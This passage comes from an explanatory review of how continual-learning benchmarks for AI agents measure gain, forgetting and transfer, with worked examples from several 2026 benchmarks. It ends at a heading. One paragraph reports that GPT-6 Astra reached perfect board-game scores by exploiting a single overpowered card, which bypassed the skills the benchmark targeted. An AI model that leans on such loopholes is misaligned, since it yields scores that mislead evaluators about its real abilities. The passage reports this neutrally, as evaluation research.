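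ACE was the most expensive system, costing more than three times as much as full history with the same model. Its playbook made almost no difference in Blind Spectrum Monitoring, where ACE earned a total reward of 19.78 out of a possible 90, compared with 19.76 when stateless. In Codebase Adaptation, however, ACE earned the highest reward of all 12 systems.

Keeping notes could also make an agent perform much worse. With the notepad harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds over 120 hands of poker in the stateless run, but only 115 when it kept its notes. With full history it won 340.

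These results show why Asawa and colleagues report gain, reward and cost together. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2%, but four of the systems that gained less performed better. Gemini 3.1 Pro with full history gained 6.2% and still ended below the reference, so it did worse with experience than GPT-5.4 did with none. Reward alone, on the other hand, would favour strong models that learn nothing.

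Cost matters because the rewards omit most of it. In Database Exploration, the reward counts queries but not the text that the model rereads before each one, so an agent could make fewer queries and still cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% for $7.60, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% for $49.60.

The models in this experiment came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can learn. The newer results below come from other benchmarks.

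### Switching saved experience on and off

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) applies the same kind of subtraction to personal assistants, which retain a user's preferences and routines between sessions. It has 204 episodes in 26 families. In one kind of family, the agent starts with an old rule, receives a correction, and must later apply the new rule without a reminder. The evaluators wipe the conversation after each episode, so the agent can benefit only from what it saved in its memory, skills or files. They then run each test episode with and without access to this saved material, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same.

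This setup tends to produce larger gains than Continual Learning Bench because Xue and colleagues measure the gap on episodes that come after the agent has had the chance to learn. Continual Learning Bench averages over the whole stream, including the first tasks, when the agent has little or no experience to use. A gain of 0.20 on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to the same gain on the other.

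All seven models benefited from saved material when they used Hermes, an open framework for personal agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4. The gain also depended on the framework. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the model, Hermes and nanobot gained 0.13, ZeroClaw gained 0.12, and Agent-Zero lost 0.08. Agent-Zero did worst on tests of simple facts such as preferences, where access to its own saved material lowered its score by 0.27.

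For information gathering, one of the benchmark's four abilities, the evaluators put the necessary reference in the agent's store themselves. The gains of 0.05 to 0.11 on the information-gathering families therefore show that the agent looks things up, which is useful but isn't learning from its own work. All four abilities have equal weight in the overall average, but information gathering supplies only 7% to 17% of the total gain, depending on the model.

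A score gap doesn't show how the agent used its experience, so Xue and colleagues also check the logs for evidence that it saved, retrieved and updated the right material. Hermes and nanobot had the same overall gain, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this log check and nanobot scored 0.57. Most of nanobot's gain came from task families that involve corrections, and it did slightly worse with experience on multi-step procedures. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the log check shows only that the agent's behaviour fits the expected route. As a stronger test, they suggest deleting or corrupting a saved item to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

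### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

An agent's gain can rise because it does better with experience or because it does worse without it. For example, one of Xue and colleagues' modifications to Hermes requires the agent to check its saved material before answering a question that depends on earlier work. With this change, the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, the largest of any version they tested.

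However, the modified agent's score with experience fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Its gain was larger only because its score without experience fell further, from 0.53 to about 0.38. Forcing an agent to search a memory that has nothing useful in it could plausibly lower its score this way. Normalised gain is about 0.28 for the original agent and 0.27 for the modified one, which removes the apparent advantage but still doesn't show that the modified agent is much worse at the job.

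A more extreme case comes from Cohort Studies, the patient survival stream in Continual Learning Bench. An agent that predicted the study's overall survival rate for every group of patients would score zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had a total score of −0.78 with its notes and about −1.58 without them. Its gain of 0.80 was the largest of the 12 systems, but its reward was the lowest. GPT-5.4 with full history had the highest reward, 0.96, and a gain of about zero. Normalising the gain doesn't fix this, because the notepad system still gets about 16% even though its predictions were worse than using the overall survival rate.

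The same model had a stateless total of +0.58 in the full-history harness. Either the notepad harness made the model much worse on a fresh task or the baseline run was unlucky. It's impossible to tell which from the paper's data, because Asawa and colleagues ran the stateless baseline only once for each system and stream. They argue that repeating it is unnecessary because the order of tasks can't affect an agent that remembers nothing. But a model can still give different answers to the same question, and one unlucky baseline inflates the gain calculated from all five stateful runs.

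Papers should therefore report the stateless score next to every gain. If a paper leaves it out, a reader can recover it by subtracting the gain from the stateful reward, then compare it with the same model's stateless score in other harnesses. For Blind Spectrum Monitoring, this subtraction gives a stateless total of about 19.8 for all 12 systems, because an agent that sees only one scan cannot know about silent channels. Since the baselines are equal, gain and reward rank the systems in the same order.

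### Learning curves, endpoints and totals

Even with a sound baseline, the ranking of two agents can depend on which part of the run the evaluator measures. Suppose one agent scores 0.40 on its first task and 0.70 on each of the next nine. Another starts at 0.40 and improves by 0.05 per task until it reaches 0.85. The first agent has the higher total, 6.70 against 6.25, while the second has the higher final score and the steeper curve. The first is the better choice for a job of ten tasks, but the second is probably better for a much longer job, even if it stops improving at 0.85.

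*Learn2Play Bench* reports four measures for its games with hidden rules. An agent plays each game for five or ten episodes in a row. Max is its best score, and Mean is its average over all episodes. Learning Gain is its average over the last two episodes minus its average over the first two, or the last three minus the first three in ten-episode sequences. Learning Slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to all the scores.

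Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest Max (80.1) and Mean (61.0) of the 11 models tested in the same harness, but Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest Learning Gain, 25.2 against 23.0. GPT-6 Astra came second on all three measures. The best human player scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on Max, with 84.3, but lower on Mean, with 53.5.

Two methods that both used the model Kimi K3 had the same Mean, 48.0, but different Learning Gains. Memory, which adds the complete record of earlier episodes to the prompt, had a Learning Gain of 16.9. EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's guiding prompt and part of its code between episodes, had a Learning Gain of only 1.8. EvoTest must have done better than Memory early on and worse later.

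Subtracting a baseline doesn't resolve this. Kimi K3 had a Mean of 31.9 when it carried nothing between episodes, so both methods appear to have gained 16.1 points, but that baseline doesn't use EvoTest's harness. Some of EvoTest's gain may come from the way its harness chooses actions, which could help from the first episode, before the agent has any experience. Or EvoTest may have learned a lot from the first episode and little afterwards. A stateless run of EvoTest would distinguish these explanations, which is why the definition of gain requires the same agent in both runs.

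Comparing the end of a run with its beginning can also be misleading. Claude Opus 5 had a Learning Gain of −5.1 even when it carried nothing between episodes, so the measure can move by several points without any learning. Half of the games change their characters or layout between episodes, and some versions may be harder than others.

Plotted curves can mislead too, because a modest average gain is easy to miss when rewards vary widely from task to task. Asawa and colleagues saw minimal gain in the overlapping curves for Codebase Adaptation, but their totals show a gain of 2.7 over the 19 bug fixes, an average of 0.14 per fix. When normalised, the gain is 23%, close to the 25% for Database Exploration.

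*EdgeBench* (2026) measures how fast agents learn within single tasks that each take at least 12 hours of work. Across its 134 tasks, this speed roughly doubled every three months with successive generations of models. However, an agent can make progress within a long task by repairing its earlier work, so this speed doesn't measure how much the agent would carry over to a different task.

### Comparing history, summaries and training

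*S3Gym* compares three ways of using experience in seven text games, including versions of chess, Minesweeper and Tetris. The agent practises under easier rules without seeing its official scores and has to judge its own moves. After every three practice games, the evaluators test it on three games, usually under stricter rules, and don't let it keep anything from the tests. A full run has 30 practice games and 11 tests. The first test comes before any practice, and the agent's score on it is the baseline.

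The benchmark reports the average score, the maximum score and AUC⁺, which is the area between the learning curve and the starting score. Parts of the curve below the starting score count as zero, so AUC⁺ is never negative, and an agent with erratic scores will usually get a positive value even if it learns nothing.

Results for the number puzzle Nullify show that AUC⁺ can reveal little on its own. With its full history in context, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.545, or 18 successes in 33 test games. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.030, or one success in 33. Both had an AUC⁺ of 1.0. GPT-5.5 was far better at the puzzle, but little of its curve lay above its first score. GPT-4.1 started at zero, so its single success counted as a gain.

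Different starting scores can also give agents with similar average scores very different AUC⁺ values. On Plants-vs-Zombies, a game of defending against waves of attackers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both averaged about 44 with full history. GPT-5.5 had the lower maximum (48 against 63), but its AUC⁺ was more than three times as high (548 against 162) because it started much lower.

Neither full histories nor summaries were better in every game. When the evaluators replaced GPT-5.5's history with a summary written by the model, its AUC⁺ rose from 0.5 to 16.8 on chess and fell from 548 to 33 on Plants-vs-Zombies. *S3Gym* attributes such differences to the kind of knowledge a game requires, because a summary can preserve a general strategy but may lose details that matter only in particular situations. That explanation is reasonable, but some of the changes may be luck, since there were three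 test games at each point.

For training, the evaluators used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and updated its weights 19 times on examples from its own practice games. On Trust Evolution, a strategy game against varied opponents, its score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and was above zero after 18 of the 19 updates. On Plants-vs-Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and never recovered. Its scores on three other games stayed at zero throughout. Training in these games could help or do lasting damage, but the evaluators did not train the larger models, so the results don't show whether training works better than keeping a history or a summary.

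### Repeated play of one board game

EBR-bench, from the research group Epoch AI, measures learning by having an agent repeatedly play one long game. The game is the introductory part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent can take notes and knows that only its last few playthroughs count.

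Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored the previous year's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level. A chart of final scores by release date would have wrongly suggested that newer models learned more from practice.

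The launch report also describes what the agents failed to learn. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The agents also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although they had many unscored playthroughs to experiment in. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they had missed some useful knowledge on their own.

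Epoch AI added a direct measure of gain, the *learning score*, later that month. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines it as the agent's better result from the last two playthroughs of a ten-playthrough run, minus its better result from a separate two-playthrough run. In the two-playthrough run, the agent knows that it must score as highly as possible immediately. This baseline isn't fully stateless, since the agent can take notes in the first playthrough and use them in the second. The learning score therefore measures the value of eight extra practice games and misses anything the agent learns from its first game.

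Learning scores were around zero or negative in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one of Epoch AI's settings, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou's newer analysis for Epoch AI, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The conclusion from the launch no longer holds for the best models. Epoch AI ran these tests itself, so the results don't depend on figures from the models' developers.

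A high score in this game can still come from a narrow discovery. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI considered this a legitimate way to play but banned the card because it let players bypass the fatigue and travel problems that the benchmark was meant to test. When Epoch AI tested several other frontier models with the card banned, their scores barely changed.

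Harness settings can affect scores as much as practice does. Epoch AI compared two thresholds for how long a conversation can get before the harness condenses it. With the lower threshold, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. If the long and short runs used different thresholds, a learning score couldn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the threshold.

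Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and the published data includes 13 of them. It couldn't erase their memories for a second run, so it calculated their learning as the better of their final two scores minus the better of their first two. The participants knew that their early games wouldn't count, which might have lowered those scores and exaggerated their improvement. Epoch AI reviewed the games and found nobody who treated the early ones as throwaways, but the human and AI learning scores are still different measures.

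## Checking what the agent retains and transfers

A gain averaged over a stream counts each task once, when the agent reaches it. An agent could learn to answer questions about refunds, spend a month on questions about stock, and finish with a large gain even though it can no longer answer the refund questions. The evaluator would notice this only by asking the refund questions again. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats evidence of retention as a condition for claiming that an agent learns continually. A better score on one task shows that memory helped on that occasion, but learning should also survive delay and interference, remain open to revision, and carry over to new tasks.

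### The score table

The standard way to record this comes from research on training neural networks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on 20 tasks in a row and tested them on all 20 after each one. They put the results in a table where R(i,j) is the score on task group j after learning group i. Here is an invented table for the database agent, which learns three groups of questions:

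| | Refunds | Stock | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning refunds | 0.60 | | |
| After learning stock | 0.50 | 0.70 | |
| After learning deliveries | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The *final average* is the mean of the bottom row, (0.40 + 0.65 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.617.

*Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on earlier groups. For each group except the last, it compares the final score with the score just after the agent learned that group. With T groups, the formula is

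backward transfer = Σ (R(T,i) − R(i,i)) / (T − 1), for i from 1 to T − 1

In the example, this is ((0.40 − 0.60) + (0.65 − 0.70)) / 2 = −0.125, so the agent lost an average of 12.5 points on the groups it had already learned.

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on a group that the agent hasn't practised yet:

forward transfer = Σ (R(i−1,i) − bᵢ) / (T − 1), for i from 2 to T

Here bᵢ is the score of an agent with no experience. The calculation needs scores from the blank part of the table. Suppose the agent scores 0.48 on stock questions after learning only refunds, and a fresh agent scores 0.40. After learning refunds and stock, the agent scores 0.56 on deliveries, compared with 0.50 for a fresh agent. Forward transfer is then (0.08 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.07. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's baseline was an untrained network, which could only guess. A language model can already do a lot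 before it gains any experience in these domains, so the baseline has to be the agent's own stateless score.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defined *forgetting* as the best earlier score on a group minus the current one. In the example it is 0.125, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed, because the scores in each column only fall. The two measures differ in size when a score rises before it falls. In an example from the paper, the score on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, but backward transfer is −0.2 because it leaves out the rise to 0.8.

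In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted both measures to agents whose notes change while the model stays fixed. They found that many memory methods with strong overall accuracy also forgot a lot. Some of that forgetting may be due to chance, because the formula compares an agent's last result with its best one. Suppose an unchanged agent solves a task half the time and is tested three times. Its best result will average 0.875 and its last result 0.5, so the formula will give an average forgetting of 0.375 even though the agent has lost nothing. Its backward transfer would average zero. Evaluators who report forgetting should therefore also run an unchanged agent through the same retests.

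### What a combined score hides

An agent can avoid forgetting by hardly changing at all, so Chaudhry and colleagues also measured *intransigence*, the inability to learn new tasks. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) includes a single score intended to capture both problems. It arranges 273 software issues from eight Python projects into sequences, and the evaluator retests the agent on every earlier issue after each new one.

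They define *plasticity* as the average score on each task just after the agent has worked on it, and *stability* as one minus forgetting. The combined score, called CL-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. For the database agent:

- plasticity = (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.70
- stability = 1 − 0.125 = 0.875
- CL-F1 = 2 × 0.70 × 0.875 / (0.70 + 0.875) = 0.78

Very different agents can get the same result:

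| | Plasticity | Stability | Final average | CL-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database agent | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.617 | 0.78 |
| An agent that learns more and forgets more | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.78 |
| An agent that never changes | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The last agent learned nothing. It scored 0.64 on every group from the start, and the formula counts that score as plasticity because it does not subtract a stateless baseline.

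Joshi and colleagues also offer a version with a weight, β, for evaluators who care more about either stability or plasticity. With β = 2, which favours stability, the three agents get 0.83, 0.73 and 0.90. With β = 0.5, which favours plasticity, they get 0.73, 0.83 and 0.69. The choice of weight reverses the ranking, so a reader needs both components and preferably the whole table. Joshi and colleagues propose these measures but don't report them for any agent. Their early trials used the original SWE-bench harness, which didn't fit the new sequences, and they considered the results unreliable.

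### Stability and plasticity in Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues use the same two words for something else. Changes such as the database migration or a new poker opponent divide each of their streams into stretches. They attribute the gain on the first task of each stretch to stability, because the agent has only older experience to go on. They attribute the gain on the remaining tasks to plasticity, because the agent has by then had feedback in the new situation. Each part is

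share of tasks of that kind × average gain on them / (maximum − average stateless score)

and the two parts add up to the normalised gain.

This stability is closer to forward transfer, and it doesn't show whether the agent can still do old tasks. Question 21 in Database Exploration is a new question about a changed database, so an agent can answer it well by reusing what it knows about the tables, even if it can no longer answer question 5.

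Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems that kept the full history had the highest plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same situation.

Little evidence supports the stability ranking. Only 20 of the benchmark's 301 tasks come first in a stretch, and six of those open a stream, when the agent has no experience to reuse. The ranking therefore depends on the other 14. The weighting also keeps stability's contribution to normalised gain small. In Blind Spectrum Monitoring, the three first scans out of 90 can contribute at most about 4%. The paper compares two systems on that stream with stabilities of 13.5% and 9%, which exceed that limit and so must be values before weighting.

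The split shows when a gain arose, but not always which ability produced it. In the Cohort Studies case where the model dismissed relevant groups of patients, it gave the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 groups, although earlier studies had contained evidence about them. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity because it happened in the third report of a stretch, but the agent's mistake was not using old knowledge.

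The example of a stability failure, from Sales Prediction, is clearer. An agent with a score of 0.945 decided its last forecast for king-size beds in New York had been too high, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. Its score fell to 0.936. It then decided the new forecast had been too low, and predicted growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. Each time, the agent gave the latest feedback more weight than everything it had seen of long-run demand.

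Poker comes closest to a test of retention, because the agent meets two opponents twice: one in hands 1–20 and 51–60, and the other in hands 21–50 and 96–120. An evaluator can compare the gain at the start of each return with the gain at the start of the first meeting with that opponent. The stability measure uses only one hand from each return, which is far too small a sample for a game with so much luck.

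### How an agent can forget while the model stays the same

In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, networks forgot earlier tasks because training changed their weights. When they trained an ordinary network five times on each task's images instead of once, backward transfer on one dataset worsened from −0.08 to −0.40. Most self-improving agents don't change the model's weights, but they can forget too. The model's answers also depend on the text and tools that the harness supplies, so changing these can make it fail a task it used to solve.

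Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoHarnessBench* by expanding the harness themselves. The benchmark has 17 streams and 802 tasks, taken from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of simulated company workflows, and Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks in professional software. Each stream has three to six stages, and each stage adds tools, skills or helper agents, starting with those that tasks need most often. Every task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available. The evaluators never remove anything, so an agent that solved a task at stage 1 still has what it needs to solve it at stage 5.

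In the basic test, which Ke and colleagues call deployment evaluation, the agent starts every stage with no memory, so a lower score on old tasks can come only from the larger harness or from chance. When the evaluators expanded the harness, the largest relative losses in backward transfer were 5.3% for added tools, 4.0% for added skills and 34.7% for added helper agents.

The last figure, from Codex on Agents' Last Exam, sounds worse than it is because it is a percentage of the agent's earlier score. *LifeMem* (2026) illustrates the same convention with a memory agent whose score on a web-browsing benchmark fell from 77.08 to 75.00, a loss of about two points that the paper reports as −2.70%. For the refund questions in the score table, a drop from 0.60 to 0.40 would be −33%. Codex passed only 4.2% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks with all the helpers available, so losing a third of its earlier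 score probably means a loss of about two percentage points, which a few tasks could account for. The paper's opening figure gives larger drops, including 46.4% for helper agents, so anyone quoting a loss from this benchmark should say how it was calculated.

The explanation for why the agent forgets is more convincing than the estimate of how much it forgets. In the helper-agent streams, a lead agent has no tools of its own and must delegate all the work. Ke and colleagues compared how it delegated the same company tasks before and after the pool of helpers grew. Its choice of helpers changed by 13% on tasks it could still solve and by 25% on tasks it could no longer solve. The lead agent more often stopped calling a helper that had been part of its earlier success than got distracted by a new one.

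A larger harness can also raise the overall score while lowering performance on earlier tasks. On the company workflows, giving an agent the whole tool catalogue instead of only the tools each task required raised its pass rate from 26.0% to 30.2% but nearly tripled its token use. Backward transfer was still negative as the catalogue grew.

Agents that learn between stages sometimes had the opposite problem. When the evaluators added tools on Agents' Last Exam, GEPA had positive backward transfer, but its forward transfer was −28.5%. Ke and colleagues define forward transfer differently from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, as the agent's score on a new group of tasks after practising on that group minus its score before. The negative figure therefore means that practice on the new tasks made the agent worse at other tasks of the same kind.

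Agents can also damage their own instructions. In *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, learn tool use, then financial questions, then biology. After the biology stage, scores on the two earlier subjects had fallen by an average of 11.82 points with GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, and 8.32 points with GRPO, which trains the weights. GEPA accepted new prompts that improved results on the current subject, even if they dropped instructions that mattered only for earlier ones.

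The average may hide where the losses occurred. Liu and colleagues report that "the base prompt optimization method" lost 25.10 points on the financial questions alone. If that method is GEPA, as seems likely, its tool-use score must have risen slightly. Their method keeps several prompts and tests each revision on examples that the old version handled. If a revision does too badly on these, the method revises another prompt or writes a new one. This method lost only 1.57 points on the earlier subjects.

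A growing memory can cause forgetting even if the agent never edits an old note. Suppose the harness gives the model the three notes that best match each question. The note about the refunds table may rank second among 20 notes but ninth among 500, so the model no longer sees it. Irrelevant notes can also do harm. Joshi and colleagues placed an unrelated issue and its fix before a coding problem and found that the model's solution changed considerably, although they measured only the change in the text, not whether the solution still worked.

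### Retesting old tasks without teaching the agent

A retest can spoil the measurement. If the agent takes notes during a retest, it relearns what it had forgotten, and every later score is too high. Repeating the exact task is also a problem because an agent with a good memory can look up its old answer. SWE-Bench-CL has this weakness because it retests the agent on issues it has already worked on.

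The following procedure avoids both problems:

1. Before the run, set aside some held-out tasks from each group. They should need the same knowledge as the practice tasks but have different answers.
2. After each group, save a copy of everything the agent can change, including its notes, skills, prompts, code, files, conversation and weights.
3. Load the copy in a separate environment. Let the agent search its memory, but turn off feedback and permanent changes.
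4. Start every retest task from the same copy and delete whatever the agent produced before starting the next one.
5. Give the same tasks to an agent with no experience.
6. Resume the stream from the saved state as if the retest had never happened.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) uses a strict version of the third step, in which the agent can search its store but can't write to it, gets no feedback and skips its usual reflection. This suits an agent that writes notes only after finishing a task. An agent that also writes working notes during a task would be at a disadvantage, so it should be allowed to write to a temporary copy of the store.

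*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) retests old skills within its stream of tasks. Its benchmark, ProcStream-RSI, has 12 rounds of eight tasks each, drawn from nine families of program repairs. Three of the families return in later rounds. Another 27 tasks, three per family, are kept in separate fixed sets for checks during the run and at the end. The returning families show whether old skills are still useful in normal work, and the fixed sets allow a comparison on identical tasks.

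Evaluators can also use saved copies to find out which notes help and which do harm. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes an agent's memory partway through three of the Continual Learning Bench streams, for example after question 30 in Database Exploration. The evaluators run later tasks with the full memory and with one entry removed, using five paired runs for each entry. This tests how an entry affects new tasks, but the same comparison would work on old ones.

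The cost depends on how much of the score table the evaluator fills in. With six groups and 20 held-out tasks in each, testing every group learned so far after each stage takes 420 attempts. Measuring only backward transfer and the final average takes 220, because the evaluator tests each group just after the agent learns it and retests the earlier groups at the end. Measuring forward transfer adds 200, half of them by a fresh agent. Claude Opus 5 cost about $6 per task in its second run through Continual Learning Exam, and at that rate the 220 attempts would cost about $1,300. The attempts can run at the same time because none affects the others.

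Retesting after every task is much more expensive. Filling in the tables for all eight SWE-Bench-CL sequences takes 5,359 attempts, compared with 273 to go through the issues once. Dong and colleagues save money by retesting only after chosen numbers of updates, but this can underestimate forgetting by missing a performance peak between two checkpoints.

Retests need more care when the environment has changed. After the migration in Database Exploration, an agent should replace its note about the old price column. If the evaluator then retests the agent on the old database, the agent will lose points for having learned correctly. The evaluator should ask the price questions on the new database, with updated answers, and check for forgetting by asking about facts that the migration did not change.

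## Combining results from several domains

What an agent learns in one domain, such as repairing code, could help or hinder it in another, such as answering database questions or dealing with customers. Evaluators have to decide whether the agent should keep one memory across all domains and how to combine its scores. Either decision can change which agent ranks highest.

### Three arrangements of the same tasks

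*AgentStream* runs the same tasks in three arrangements. In the *isolated* arrangement, the agent has a separate memory for each domain. In the other two, it has one memory for all domains. It finishes each domain before starting the next in the *sequential* arrangement, while tasks from all domains are mixed together in the *interleaved* arrangement. Tasks from the same domain come in the same relative order in all three arrangements.

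The isolated arrangement measures learning within a domain. It can't show transfer between domains because the agent carries nothing across.

Subtracting the isolated score from the interleaved score gives the net effect of experience in other domains. By its tenth customer-service task, an agent in a stream of six equal domains has done the same nine customer-service tasks as an isolated agent, plus about 45 tasks from other domains. Because the difference is a net effect, helpful and harmful experience could cancel out, for example if notes about code help with customer service and notes about exam questions hurt it.

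The sequential arrangement shows how an agent copes with a new domain when all its experience comes from other domains. In this experiment, the domains always come in the same order, with AppWorld first and the customer-service benchmark Tau2 last, so an evaluator can't tell whether a change on Tau2 comes from its position or from something particular to customer service. The agent also never returns to AppWorld, so the arrangement doesn't measure backward transfer.

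AppWorld provides a useful check because it comes first. The agent has no experience from other domains yet, so its sequential and isolated scores should differ only by chance. Averages over three task orders differ by at most 2.4 points, but single runs differ more. With the method ACE and the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, one task order gave 44.9 in the isolated run and 38.2 in the sequential run, a 6.7-point gap that transfer cannot explain.

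Rotating the order of the domains would correct for position. With six domains, six orders are enough to put each domain in every position once. *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests three orders of mathematics, science and code, and its method has the highest final average in all three. These orders don't fully balance position, because mathematics comes last twice and never in the middle.

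An evaluator can test whether experience in one domain helps in another by building a memory in the first, freezing it and testing it in the second. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this and found fairly stable benefits between tool-use environments. The effect was more often neutral or negative between different kinds of household task in the text simulation ALFWorld.

Task order can also affect results within a single domain. *EASE* (2026) reports success rates between 54.2% and 57.5% for six orders of the same 120 ALFWorld tasks. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tests a system that tries to save time by guessing an agent's next steps. Across three task orders, its accuracy varied by at most 1.6 points without memory and up to 4.4 points with it. On ALFWorld, accuracy was 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped and 42.4% when they were shuffled. The order sometimes changed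 which memory setting was best, but the best setting always beat no memory.

### What the experiment found

*AgentStream* tested five methods on 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks, using three task orders and three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7). The methods were ACE, A-MEM, ReasoningBank, AutoSkill and Harness. AutoSkill extracts reusable skills from past work, and Harness revises the agent's prompt, skills and memory together. The agents never saw correct answers while they worked, so they had to learn from error messages and their own judgement.

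Each arrangement produced 45 results, one for every combination of model, method and task order. Of the 135 results, 44 were below the score of the same model without accumulated experience. The average gain was 1.4 points in the isolated arrangement, 0.8 in the sequential one and 0.9 in the interleaved one. These gains amount to roughly two to four extra tasks out of 300. The paper concludes that interleaved streams generally work better than sequential ones, but their average gains differ by less than half a task, and the experiment used only one order of domains.

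GPT-5.4, the weakest model without experience, lost between 0.3 and 0.8 points on average in every arrangement. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.0 to 2.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.9 to 1.8. The paper attributes the losses to a weak model failing too often at first and filling its memory with poor examples.

That is plausible, but each of the two stronger models gained mostly in one domain. About three-quarters of Gemini's gain came from web research, where the model without experience solved only 17 of 50 tasks. The paper uses that one baseline for every comparison, so a baseline score that was low by chance could explain much of the gain. Nearly all of Claude's gain came from customer service. Without that domain, its average gain across all methods and arrangements falls from about 1.2 points to 0.2. GPT-5.4 still shows an average loss when customer service is left out.

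No method was best for every model and arrangement. Averaged over the three arrangements, A-MEM was the best method for GPT-5.4 and Claude but the worst for Gemini, for which ACE was best. ACE gained 2.3 points in the isolated arrangement but lost 1.3 in the interleaved one, while ReasoningBank's gain rose from 0.8 to 1.8 points.

The difference may come from how these methods deliver their notes to the model. ACE puts its whole playbook in the prompt, so the model reads advice about customer service while it repairs code. By the end of the interleaved stream, ACE's playbook for Claude averaged 1,251 entries. ReasoningBank looks up only the entries that seem relevant. However, about 70% of the drop in Claude's ACE score between the two arrangements came from customer service, so this may not apply to mixed work in general.

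### Working through one average

GPT-5.4 reached its best average with A-MEM in the interleaved arrangement, rising from 45.8 to 50.4. The table gives the underlying scores, averaged over three task orders.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Without experience | With A-MEM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Everyday applications | 44.6 | 37.9 | −6.7 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 66.0 | 65.3 | −0.7 |
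| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 50.0 | 52.7 | +2.7 |
| HLE | Expert exam questions | 2.0 | 8.7 | +6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 62.0 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Tau2 | Customer service for a telecom company | 50.0 | 76.0 | +26.0 |

The changes across the six benchmarks add up to 28 points, an average gain of 4.7. Tau2 accounts for 4.3 points of that average. The other five benchmarks gained an average of only 0.4 points each.

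The Tau2 gain is unreliable. The Tau2 scores in the three task orders were 82, 94 and 52, with a standard deviation of 21.6. In the order where Tau2 scored 52, the average over all six benchmarks was 46.0, almost the same as the 45.8 without experience.

Scores can swing this much even when domains are not mixed. When A-MEM had a separate memory for customer service, it scored 12, 54 and 84 on the same 50 tasks in different orders. Those scores average 50, which is also what GPT-5.4 scored without experience, so in a table of averages A-MEM would appear to have had no effect on customer service.

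The overall gain was also expensive. In a single evaluation, the interleaved agent with A-MEM cost $1.89 per task, compared with $0.30 for the model without it.

Recalculating an average with each domain left out in turn shows whether it depends on one domain. Without Tau2, A-MEM's interleaved gain falls from 4.7 to 0.4 points. Its gain for GPT-5.4 over all three arrangements falls from 3.0 to 1.1 points, which is still the highest of the five methods.

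Chen and colleagues did a similar check on EvoLink-Bench. They ran GPT-6.1 Terra on 290 turns from the benchmark's skills level and compared its scores with learning updates on and off. With updates on, Codex scored 3.5 points higher and OpenCode scored 6.2 points higher. When they removed the 50 turns that used D3, a charting library, Codex scored 1.7 points lower with updates on, and OpenCode's gain shrank to 1.6 points.

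Codex, one of the harnesses tested, did better with updates on in 10 of 24 streams, the same in six and worse in eight. Its average change was positive even though it improved in fewer than half of the streams.

### Ways to combine the scores

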